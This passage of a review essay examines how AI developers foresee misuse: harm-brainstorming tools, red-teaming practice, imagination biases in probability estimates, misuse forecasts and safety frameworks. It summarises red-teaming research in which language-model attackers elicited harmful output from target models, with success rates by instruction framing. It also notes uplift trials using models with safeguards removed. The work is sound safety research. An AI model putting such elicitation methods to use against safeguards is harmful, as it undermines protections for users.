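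The word "misuse" at the top of a tab may explain much of the effect. Two participants said that when they worked unaided, they went through intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses in turn. A sheet of paper with the same three headings might have helped them just as much. No group received such a sheet or was simply asked how someone could misuse the application. The experiments on premortems and threat modelling lack the same comparison.

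The participants also started from a low level. In interviews during the tool's design, none of the six people without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms when writing prompts. Almost any reminder might help people who have never thought about harms. The unaided test came straight after the training, so it can't show whether the habit lasts.

Some people disliked what they learned. One was glad to know about potential misuses but felt anxious and disappointed that they could do so little about them. Another warned that people have an "empathy quota", and that worrying about problems they can't fix might displace more useful work. Farsight suggested no remedies during the experiment. The researchers later added links to safety resources, and they warn that people ignore alarms they can't act on.

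### Learning from past incidents

Another tool, BLIP, uses published articles rather than invented harms. It collects about 5,700 summaries of undesirable consequences from technology magazines and other online articles, and sorts them by the part of life they affect, such as health or politics. In *BLIP*, Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) first asked nine computer science researchers to list consequences of technology in their field from memory and by searching online. Using BLIP, these researchers then added an average of seven more. Six other researchers used the tool to consider their own projects, and all found several relevant consequences, in less than 15 minutes on average.

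Every entry in BLIP describes something that a journalist or researcher has already reported, which keeps its users from relying on far-fetched ideas. But the experiment mainly shows that people recognise relevant problems when they see them. Copying seven entries from a catalogue doesn't necessarily make someone better at imagining consequences that aren't in it. BLIP also has no separate category for misuse, so a scam and an unforeseen side effect on teenagers' health could both count towards the seven. Pang and colleagues measured how many consequences people listed, not whether any of them later occurred.

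A long catalogue is only useful if people can find the relevant cases. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) addresses this by matching 2,034 recorded incidents with 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products. A language model, GPT-4o, describes each product and incident by eight features, such as its technology, field of use and intended users. RiskLens then scores every possible pair by adding a weight for each matching feature and another that depends on how similar the two descriptions are. The feature weights range from 0.49 for how people interact with the system to 1.18 for the type of technology.

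For an email marketing tool, for example, RiskLens picked an incident in which researchers got ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. This could alert the marketing company to customers who might use its tool for phishing. A simpler method that compared only the wording picked an incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a user, a malfunction that has little to do with email.

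When GPT-4o compared 246 pairs of recommendations, it preferred the one from RiskLens 86.2% of the time. RiskLens had learned its weights from relevance scores that GPT-4o also supplied, so the test partly measures how well RiskLens reproduces GPT-4o's own judgements. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is some reassurance. After the researchers added 13 features based on users' comments, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, the preference rate rose to 91.4%. But they had also changed the judging criteria to reflect those comments, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

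Tang and colleagues also tried RiskLens on 150 products from a later 20-month period, and GPT-4o preferred its recommendations 85.3% of the time. This shows that the method still finds incidents that GPT-4o judges relevant to newer products, but it doesn't test foresight, because it doesn't show that those products went on to cause similar harm. The researchers already have much of the material for a stricter test. They could have RiskLens use the 346 incidents in their first collection to predict which harms each type of product would cause, and then compare the predictions with the 1,688 incidents they added later.

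In a separate study, 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, drew up a plan for assessing one product's risks, used RiskLens and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no comparison group and nobody else rated the plans, so the higher ratings may come partly from having a second attempt or wanting to please the researchers. One participant said citing real incidents made a decision "feel more defensible". Being able to explain a decision to colleagues is helpful, but a well-documented decision can still be wrong.

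### People who would rather not take part

Volunteers for these studies probably care more about harm than the average engineer does. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked beyond such volunteers, spending about 22 hours observing a technology company with a responsible AI team, templates and training. Most of the data scientists ignored these resources. One filled in only the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task, and another team completed its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

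The researchers then built a system that writes surprising stories about how a particular product could cause severe harm. In one, software that schedules lift maintenance keeps postponing repairs to the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it. The researchers ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special commitment to responsible AI. Those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary machine-written ones, and named five times as many new categories of harm.

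The extra time could account for the extra categories, but getting reluctant engineers to spend that time is most of the difficulty. Both groups read stories by a language model, so the comparison also suggests that the content of a machine-written example matters. However, the researchers counted categories of every kind of harm without checking whether any were likely to occur, and the lift story describes an accident rather than deliberate misuse. A story about a fraudster might engage engineers just as well, but this result doesn't show that it would.

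AHA!, a tool from 2023, also has a language model write examples of how an AI system's failures might affect different groups of people. Farsight builds on this idea and notes that AHA!'s evaluation consisted of interviews with responsible AI researchers, who least need persuading to think about harm. Because AHA! starts from a system failure, it is better suited to anticipating accidents than misuse, where the system may work exactly as intended.

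Some evaluations only ask people for their opinions of a method. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (2026) surveyed 30 design professionals after they watched videos about a set of cards on the values and harms of AI. Their answers help show whether designers would adopt the cards, but the survey did not count any harms that designers found using them.

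### What red-teamers are told to look for

AI red-teaming has a similar problem, because the people who run an exercise decide in advance what testers should look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier pieces of work, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. Their instructions ranged from a general request to make the AI behave badly to a named area of risk with its own subcategories and definitions.

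To see how much the wording matters, the researchers rewrote instructions from five real exercises to cover three areas of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. A language model followed each version in 100 attempts to get harmful output from each of five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

| Success rate when the instructions | Included them | Left them out |
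|---|---|---|
| Examples of harm | 21.7% | 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% | 18.7% |

Eliciting harmful output is a different skill from foreseeing misuse. The instructions had already named the harm, so an attacker could succeed repeatedly without thinking of any misuse that the developer had overlooked. The attackers were also all models, so the finding about definitions may not apply to people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may have triggered the models' safety training and made them refuse, which is unlikely to happen to an engineer in a brainstorming session. Examples might help people get started but also keep them close to what they have just read. The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how varied they were.

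The evidence is also weaker than the number of attempts suggests. The five original exercises differed in whether they included examples or definitions, but some other difference between them could explain the results. The researchers deliberately varied only the area of harm and the level of detail.

Their finding about the area of harm carries over better. Naming a different area typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as switching the model under test (1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". If a developer tells its red team to look for psychological harm and the team finds little, the developer has learned nothing about fraud.

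### Scenarios and red teams in practice

Computing researchers have quickly taken up scenario writing, but they seldom use it to anticipate threats. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) found 59 papers from the previous ten years that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology. Most appeared in 2022 or later. The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn what users and other affected people need or value. Ten papers used scenarios mainly to anticipate threats and risks, including malicious use, security flaws and other harms, and four of those ten were about AI.

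The review sorted the papers by aim and by who took part, but did not examine whether any scenario came true. Many scenario writers would consider that the wrong test, because they want to help people prepare for several possible futures, not to predict one. That defence is reasonable for a workshop about what a community wants from technology. It is less convincing when a company uses scenarios to choose its safeguards, because preparing for the wrong misuses will leave its users exposed to the real ones.

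People without professional expertise in the technology helped to write or evaluate the scenarios in 64% of the papers, but they often only gave opinions on scenarios that somebody else had written. Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers that involved non-experts least. A retired teacher who reads an engineer's list of scams, for example, can say which ones sound plausible but may never get the chance to describe one that fooled a neighbour.

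Evidence from inside companies is less encouraging. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who do AI red-teaming or work closely with it. Eleven said testing started only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean redesigning the product and missing a deadline. One tester's team found a fundamental flaw in weather forecasting software, and furious leaders ordered the attacks to stop. Another recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, a boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win.

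Some organisations had reduced red teaming to whatever regulators required. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the system repeat them. An engineer at an online shopping company said regulators were unlikely to single it out, so it aimed to be the "second least" compliant company in its industry. A red team with that goal has no reason to look for misuses that regulators haven't already listed, even if it has a better technique for imagining them.

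Insiders' knowledge could also hinder their testing. One interviewee said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines and become less creative. This fits the concern that developers picture an attacker much like themselves. Another company had partly remedied the problem by recruiting particularly aggressive users to join its professional testers.

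Seventeen people are too few to represent an industry, especially when more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year and several were university researchers. Chinese rules also focus on particular kinds of content, which may make keyword lists more common in China. But Nahar and colleagues saw similar box-ticking at the company they observed, so the problem isn't limited to one country or to red-teaming. Some governments already require developers to complete AI impact assessments, which are structured questionnaires about how a system could affect people. Regulators know little about whether these assessments work, and *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) noted that researchers had done little to test them.

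### Machine-written scenarios

A language model can write a hundred misuse scenarios in minutes. It can also help keep misuse in a team's discussion. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) instructs its model to make each risk specific and assign it to one of six categories, including malicious uses, so even a team that would rather discuss bias may have to consider deliberate misuse.

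The quality of machine-generated harms is uneven. Pang and colleagues avoided purely machine-written consequences in BLIP partly because earlier attempts had produced "rather generic" ones. For the maths tutor, Farsight sometimes suggested that scammers could use it to explain complicated investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found this relevant and others thought it unrealistic, though one said that even a wrong suggestion helped people think beyond the obvious uses. Better instructions can make the output less bland. Raters found 78% of Nahar and colleagues' stories surprising, compared with 35% of those from a simple prompt, although a story can be surprising because it is very unlikely.

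A more basic worry is that a model trained on existing text, or a tool that searches past incidents, will mostly repeat harms that people already know about. Many developers would still benefit, because their model cards included little about malicious use. Even a reminder to consider fraud would have helped some of them. These methods would be less useful to anyone looking for threats that nobody has written about.

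If every team consults the same model, their lists may also become more alike. Suppose a product has 20 real misuses and each of five teams has a 40% chance of thinking of each one. Each team finds eight on average, and the five together find about 18. Suppose all five then receive the same list from the model, which contains six of the 20. If the teams think less for themselves as a result, and their chance of finding each of the other 14 falls to 15%, each team still finds about eight on average, but the five together find only about 14. Scoring each team separately would not reveal this loss. If their chance instead stays at 40%, each team finds between 11 and 12 on average, and the five together find about 19.

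The Farsight experiment gives some reason to expect the better outcome. Users combined the model's suggestions into new ones. After using the tool, they also listed more harms without it. One user read that both moderators and hate groups might use a toxicity detector, and realised that the hate groups could threaten the moderators. The suggestions also varied with each person's prompt, so people did not all see the same list. However, the researchers ask whether such a tool could draw too much attention to some harms and lead people to overlook others.

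Their data may contain part of the answer. All 42 participants listed harms for the same article summariser after using one of the three aids, so someone could count how many harms any two people in a group had in common. If Farsight users' lists overlapped much more than those of people who had the guide, a company would gain less from asking several Farsight users. Newer models would probably write better scenarios than the models used in these experiments, but teams given the same list would still share its omissions.

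## Does imagining a misuse make it seem likelier than it is?

Tools such as Farsight help people list more harms, but developers can't build a safeguard against every one, so someone has to estimate which misuses are likely. The main objection to imagination exercises is that they may distort these estimates. People tend to judge an event more probable after picturing it, even though they have learned nothing new about it. A team could therefore identify more of the possible misuses but judge their likelihood less accurately.

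In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of his book on intelligence analysis, Heuer writes that building a detailed scenario makes an event easier to imagine and so raises its perceived probability. CIA analysts who used techniques suited to unlikely hypotheses, such as ACH, usually came to take the unlikely scenario a little more seriously. That helps when an organisation has been too quick to dismiss a danger, but the estimate would probably rise whether or not the danger was real.

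### Imagining and explaining

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than the others did. Carter won, so their predictions were more accurate, but only because Carroll had assigned them the candidate who won.

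In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the defending champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but it did not change their predictions of the team's record. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined event gave much the same answers as students who only pictured it. A vivid paragraph about a fraudster might therefore affect how likely assessors think the fraud is, even before anyone has analysed it.

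Other researchers found the effect when people explained an event. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a 1977 experiment in which participants read psychiatric patients' case histories. They then explained why an event, such as a suicide, might have happened later in a patient's life. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, but they still rated it as more likely afterwards. In a later study of this kind, on theories about society, people's extra confidence lasted at least a week.

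One explanation for the effect is that people judge probability by how easily examples come to mind. Koehler proposed another in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such experiments. He argues that people temporarily assume the event occurs and ask how well it fits the evidence, which leads them to neglect the alternatives. In a premortem, people are told to assume that the plan has failed. On Koehler's account, we should expect them to lose some confidence even in a sound plan.

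Unlikely events can also seem likelier when they are easy to imagine. In two experiments, *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* tested how mock jurors respond to a defendant who says that an incriminating DNA match is a coincidence. The results suggest that jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match.

None of these experiments involved AI misuse, and many of the participants were students. The experiments show that imagining an event changes people's estimates, but not that it makes those estimates less accurate.

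### Naming the parts

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a broader account in *Support Theory* (1994). They hold that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that an event usually seems more probable when its description lists specific forms it could take. For example, people tend to give "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" a higher probability than "death due to an accident", though both cover the same deaths. By the same reasoning, "someone will use this model for fraud" should seem less likely than a list of five frauds that ends with "or any other kind".

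Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors and medical students. In one experiment, 59 hospital doctors read about a woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above". The others were also given three more diagnoses, which the first group should have counted under "none of the above". The first group gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while the second gave it and the three extra diagnoses a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was given 31% by the first group and 16% by the second.

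In another experiment, 52 experienced doctors read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

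All four groups gave estimates above the rates reported in the medical literature. The effect disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students put the same patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% and the chance of dying at 21%, which adds up to almost 100%.

The wording also affected what people decided to do. When a description of a patient with a headache and fever said that many diagnoses were possible and named sinusitis as one, 20% of medical students recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. A list of misuse scenarios could similarly lead developers to add safeguards.

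Support theory has exceptions. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which the probabilities people gave for the parts sometimes added up to less than the probability they gave for the whole. A developer therefore can't assume that every detailed list inflates estimates, or correct all estimates by a standard amount.

### What people miss when a list is incomplete

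The doctors with the short list gave too little weight to unlisted possibilities. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found a similar problem in 1978 with fault trees, diagrams that break a failure into its possible causes. They showed car mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with branches such as the ignition, the fuel system and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other mechanics saw a tree with three major branches missing.

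The second group should have moved all the cases from the missing branches into "all other problems", but they moved only about half, and people who weren't mechanics did worse. For example, if the missing branches accounted for 40 of the 100 cars, about 20 would have ended up under unrelated causes.

This weakens the objection to imagination exercises, because estimates made without them are also biased. A developer with a short list of misuses will probably underestimate the likelihood of everything not on it, even if the list includes a line for "other misuse". Adding scenarios reduces this error but may inflate the estimates for the new entries.

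Uneven inflation distorts the ranking of scenarios, as when a team describes one scenario in a page of vivid detail and another in a single line. If the team describes every scenario in the same detail and all the probabilities double, the ranking stays the same. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of specificity.

### Tetlock's scenario exercise

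The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the effect by having political experts imagine a range of scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Consultants sell this technique to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* summarises these results from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*.

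They had also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate. Tetlock thinks this happened because each story was vivid and plausible, which made it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

The experts most affected were specialists in the subject who were also "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded people who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but here the hedgehogs' readiness to dismiss odd possibilities protected them. An AI company would naturally pick open-minded specialists for a scenario workshop, whose estimates may suffer most.

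The total of 158% was at least recognizably wrong, because only one of the futures for Canada could happen. Several misuses can all happen, so their probabilities can correctly add up to more than 100%. The total is still the number of scenarios the team expects to occur. If the probabilities for fifty scenarios add up to 2,000%, the team expects about 20 of them, and it can check whether any earlier product was misused in that many ways.

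### Why detailed stories mislead

Adding a detail to a story can make it more convincing, but it can't make it more probable. Suppose a team imagines the following misuse of a voice-cloning product:

1. A scammer chooses this product over its competitors.
2. The scammer finds a usable recording of someone's grandson.
3. The company fails to notice.
4. The grandmother answers the call and believes it.
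5. She sends money before anyone stops her.

If a misuse scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Heuer warns that people often average the probabilities instead of multiplying them. They would then put the whole scenario at 70%, and adding a sixth step with a 90% chance would raise their estimate, although the true probability would fall to about 15%.

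Multiplying the overall chances of each step can underestimate the chance of the whole sequence, because the steps may not be independent. A scammer skilled enough to manage the first few steps will probably manage the rest too. If each step has a 70% chance overall, and everyone who succeeds at one step succeeds at all of them, the chance of the whole sequence is also 70%.

The 17% also applies to only one attempt. If ten scammers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 84%. Others may reach the same result in a different way. So the low probability of a detailed story is no reason to think that the misuse it illustrates is unlikely.

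### Is it better to overrate a misuse than to overlook it?

Defenders of imagination exercises can reply that for rare and severe misuse, overlooking a scenario may do far more harm than overestimating its likelihood. Suppose a misuse has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $1 billion of harm, an average of $1 million a year. A safeguard that would prevent it costs $200,000 a year. A team that never imagines the misuse doesn't buy the safeguard and is $800,000 a year worse off on average than if it had. A team that imagines the misuse but puts the chance at 1 in 100 buys the safeguard and loses nothing by its overestimate, because the safeguard is worth buying at the true probability too.

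The reply fails when the response is expensive. The second team expects the misuse to cause an average of $10 million of harm a year, so it would also pay $5 million a year for a safeguard. That would leave it $4 million a year worse off, a bigger loss than the first team's. The reply therefore justifies listing and studying a severe scenario, but it gives weaker support for acting on the first estimate of its probability.

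### Ways to correct the estimates

A simple remedy is to have people explain more than one outcome. In three experiments, Hirt and Markman asked participants to explain one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias, even when that outcome wasn't the opposite of the first, because it prompted people to think of further alternatives. But the second outcome had to be plausible. A team that has explained how criminals came to use its product could also explain how criminals tried the product and went back to an older method.

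Asking about frequencies instead of probabilities may help too. Tversky and Koehler found that naming the parts of an event inflated estimates less when people judged frequencies. Asking "Of 100 products like this one, how many would scammers use within a year?" might therefore produce better answers than asking "How likely is it that scammers will use this product?"

A developer could also ask people who did not write the scenarios to estimate how likely the scenarios are. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends a similar combination for intelligence agencies, in which forecasting supplements red team analysis and scenario planning. Separate estimators are less attached to a scenario, but they may be just as impressed by it if they read the same vivid story.

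The evidence is mixed on whether the people who imagine a scenario should be different from those who estimate its likelihood. In some experiments, observers judged how likely a decision was to be right more accurately than the people who had made it. Koehler found the opposite in 1994, possibly because people who have to come up with an answer consider several before choosing one. A reader who sees only the finished scenario misses that step. Giving the estimators short, plain summaries of equal length, along with reasons each scenario might fail, could reduce both problems, though nobody seems to have tested this on misuse.

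Averaging several people's estimates helped in the trial of ACH with 50 analysts, and it would help here if people's errors differ, but it can't remove an error they share. If the true chance of a misuse is 10% and three people who have read the same alarming story estimate 20%, 30% and 40%, their average is 30%, which is still 20 percentage points too high.

Discussion can also help. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock gave four reasons for his team's success in a US government forecasting tournament: it recruited the right people, let them interact, trained them, and used an algorithm that pushed their combined forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. Estimators could write down their own figures before discussing them, so that the most confident person doesn't influence everyone else.

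To learn whether these methods improve foresight, we have to score forecasts against outcomes. A common score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a misuse never happens, someone who gave it a 60% chance scores 0.36, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.04. If it does happen, they score 0.16 and 0.64.

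Testing whether imagining a misuse makes people overestimate its likelihood requires a probability and a deadline. Heuer describes an analyst who wrote that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week" and meant a 30% chance. A colleague who had helped prepare the article thought the chance was about 80%. Both had believed they agreed until someone asked for figures.

### Forecasts of biological misuse

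Researchers have begun to collect probability estimates for AI misuse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median estimate rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

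Most respondents underestimated how soon AI would do that. They didn't expect it until after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

Forecasters in a later survey made the opposite mistake. The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three main tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these predictions with the results.

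| Novices who complete all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Only about five novices succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the models may still provide a moderate benefit. The results also apply only to models from mid-2025. Still, this is one of the few forecasts about a step towards a misuse that have been checked against a result, and most forecasters overestimated how much the models would help with that step.

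Nobody varied how much the forecasters imagined beforehand, so the trial can't show that imagination caused the error. The virologists also greatly overestimated how well the group without language models would do. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

An expert who stood by both answers in the first survey should have raised the estimate for 2028 to about 1.5% on learning that AI had already passed the virology test, but the median in the later survey was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the surveys had different mixes of respondents and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. Some respondents may have doubted that the test measured a practical danger. Or the capability may have seemed more alarming when the question named it and asked people to assume it, as Koehler's account would predict.

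Estimates in the later survey also varied very widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The range narrowed greatly, but these people had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some of the agreement may not reflect better knowledge.

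Events are unlikely to show soon which estimate is right. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would barely help anyone choose between the two figures. Forecasts of smaller outcomes that are known sooner, such as the Active Site results, can at least show who tends to exaggerate.

### Turning estimates into models of cyber risk

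*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks the estimate down further. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, combining for each the number of attackers, how often they try, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage it causes. The researchers first estimated these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then how the factors would change as AI systems scored higher on two tests of hacking ability.

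For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. A computer then drew values from these ranges many times to produce a range for the total damage. To cover all nine models, Murray and colleagues had language models play the part of experts.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and no one has scored the results against actual attacks. The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the AI tests became harder. The language models' estimates of additional harm were usually lower and less uncertain than the experts' estimates, but not necessarily more accurate.

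With a model of this kind, people multiply the steps of a story instead of averaging them, but they also multiply their errors. If imagination inflates each of the four factors by 50%, the total is about five times too high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). Murray and colleagues emphasise that experts can use such a model to find exactly where they disagree, which may be its main benefit for now. Two people who differ about the risk of an attack might discover that they agree on everything except how many criminals would attempt it, and then look for evidence on that.

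### Do subject experts forecast better?

The superforecasters did best in the Active Site survey and the virologists worst, but the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues caution against drawing a firm conclusion from a single result.

Larger studies also give little evidence that specialists forecast better. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. Expertise in a project's field did not improve accuracy, though academics did slightly better than non-academics. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the projects found, as forecasters in the Active Site trial also did, but the average forecast still predicted well which effects would be large.

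Experts do have some skill at forecasting, however. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, summarises almost 20 years of Tetlock's research as showing that experts forecast badly, but better than other people and worse than simple algorithms. According to *Long range subjective probability*, which revisits questions Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and nuclear weapons, reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The mechanics in the fault-tree study also noticed missing causes better than people without their training did.

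Specialists may therefore be more useful for finding misuses missing from a list than for estimating how likely each one is. A developer who wants estimates has reason to include people with good forecasting records, whatever their field, and to be wary of giving extra weight to those who seem most certain. In DellaVigna and Vivalt's data, forecasters more confident in their accuracy tended to be less accurate.

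## How should AI developers collect and vet misuse scenarios before release?

If a developer asks specialists to find misuses and good forecasters to estimate how likely those misuses are, it has to keep the two tasks separate, then make sure somebody acts on the results. Many leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that explain how they manage the most severe risks from their models, but few of these frameworks explain how the company looks for misuses it hasn't thought of.

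### What companies and regulators already require

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation such as influence operations, and loss of control over a model. Staff develop scenarios for these risks, drawing on the company's own research and, where appropriate, on outside experts and governments. They estimate the probability and severity of every risk except manipulation, which OpenAI is still working out how to assess. The company thinks monitoring after release will often deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand.

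OpenAI's framework defines severe harm to include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. Ordinary fraud rarely reaches that level. If scammers took $5,000 from each of 200,000 people, the total would be $1 billion, but each incident would be far below the threshold. Fraud is the largest group of recorded misuses, and OpenAI has other rules against scams, but its most formal procedure is for catastrophes.

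Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also concentrates on catastrophes and leaves other harms to the company's usage policy. It is fairly specific about who might cause a catastrophe. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and another concerns a well-funded team that might include recent PhDs. In its first risk report under the policy, Anthropic focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". That is a sensible use of limited time, but a focus on salient risks will, almost by definition, miss the misuses that developers overlook.

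The law now requires some of this work. California makes large developers publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains. The EU's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since 2 August 2026.

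The code's most relevant chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would cover five to 15 companies. Companies that sign agree to list the severe risks their model could pose, develop scenarios for each risk, and estimate how likely and how severe each risk is. They can draw on incident databases, expert panels, and interviews with members of the public. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must repeat the process until every risk is acceptable.

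The code lets companies decide how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, and they can express an estimate as a label such as "moderate". They must specify which threat actors they have in mind when they protect a model from theft, but the measure on scenarios has no such requirement.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and the highest was 32%. Nine companies scored zero on commitment to looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or explained how a threat could lead to harm. No company published probability or severity scores. OpenAI had once gone further by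 assigning a team to add new categories of risk and admitting that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

These scores measure what companies promise in public, and some companies may do more in private. The Future of Life Institute (2025), for instance, describes Anthropic as mapping scenarios by actor, attack pathway and harm. Stelling and colleagues set a deliberately high standard, and they finished before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Still, outsiders can't tell from most of these documents how a company searches for unfamiliar misuses, if it does.

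### Describing who might misuse a system

Companies also differ in how they describe potential attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the descriptions in 12 frameworks. Magic, a company that develops AI for writing software, imagines a talented computer science student who spends three months and $1 million on an attack. OpenAI mentions "professional hackers". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe anyone. Two companies could therefore report testing for the same risk even though one imagined a student and the other a government.

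Zhang proposes that developers describe each threat actor by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table applies these attributes to two people who might misuse a hypothetical voice-cloning service.

| Attribute | Range of the tiers | Phone scammer | Abusive former partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Using prompts to advancing the field | Lowest | Lowest |
| Prior domain knowledge | None to mastery | High | Low |
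| Organisational capacity | One person or a few to an institution of 100 or more | Small group | One person |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources to large facilities | Public resources | Public resources |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 to over $10 million | Up to $50,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time horizon | Under a day to over six months | Up to a week | Over six months |

A company that pictured only "a low-skilled actor" might treat a scammer and a victim's former partner alike. But limiting how many voices each account can copy would hinder the scammer, who needs many victims, without stopping the former partner, who has one target.

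The attributes describe what people are able to do but leave out their aims, which a misuse scenario has to include. They also leave out what someone knows about the victim, which is the former partner's main advantage. Zhang designed the attributes for weapons and cyberattacks, where these gaps may matter less. A developer that adapts them to fraud or harassment should add both aims and knowledge of the victim.

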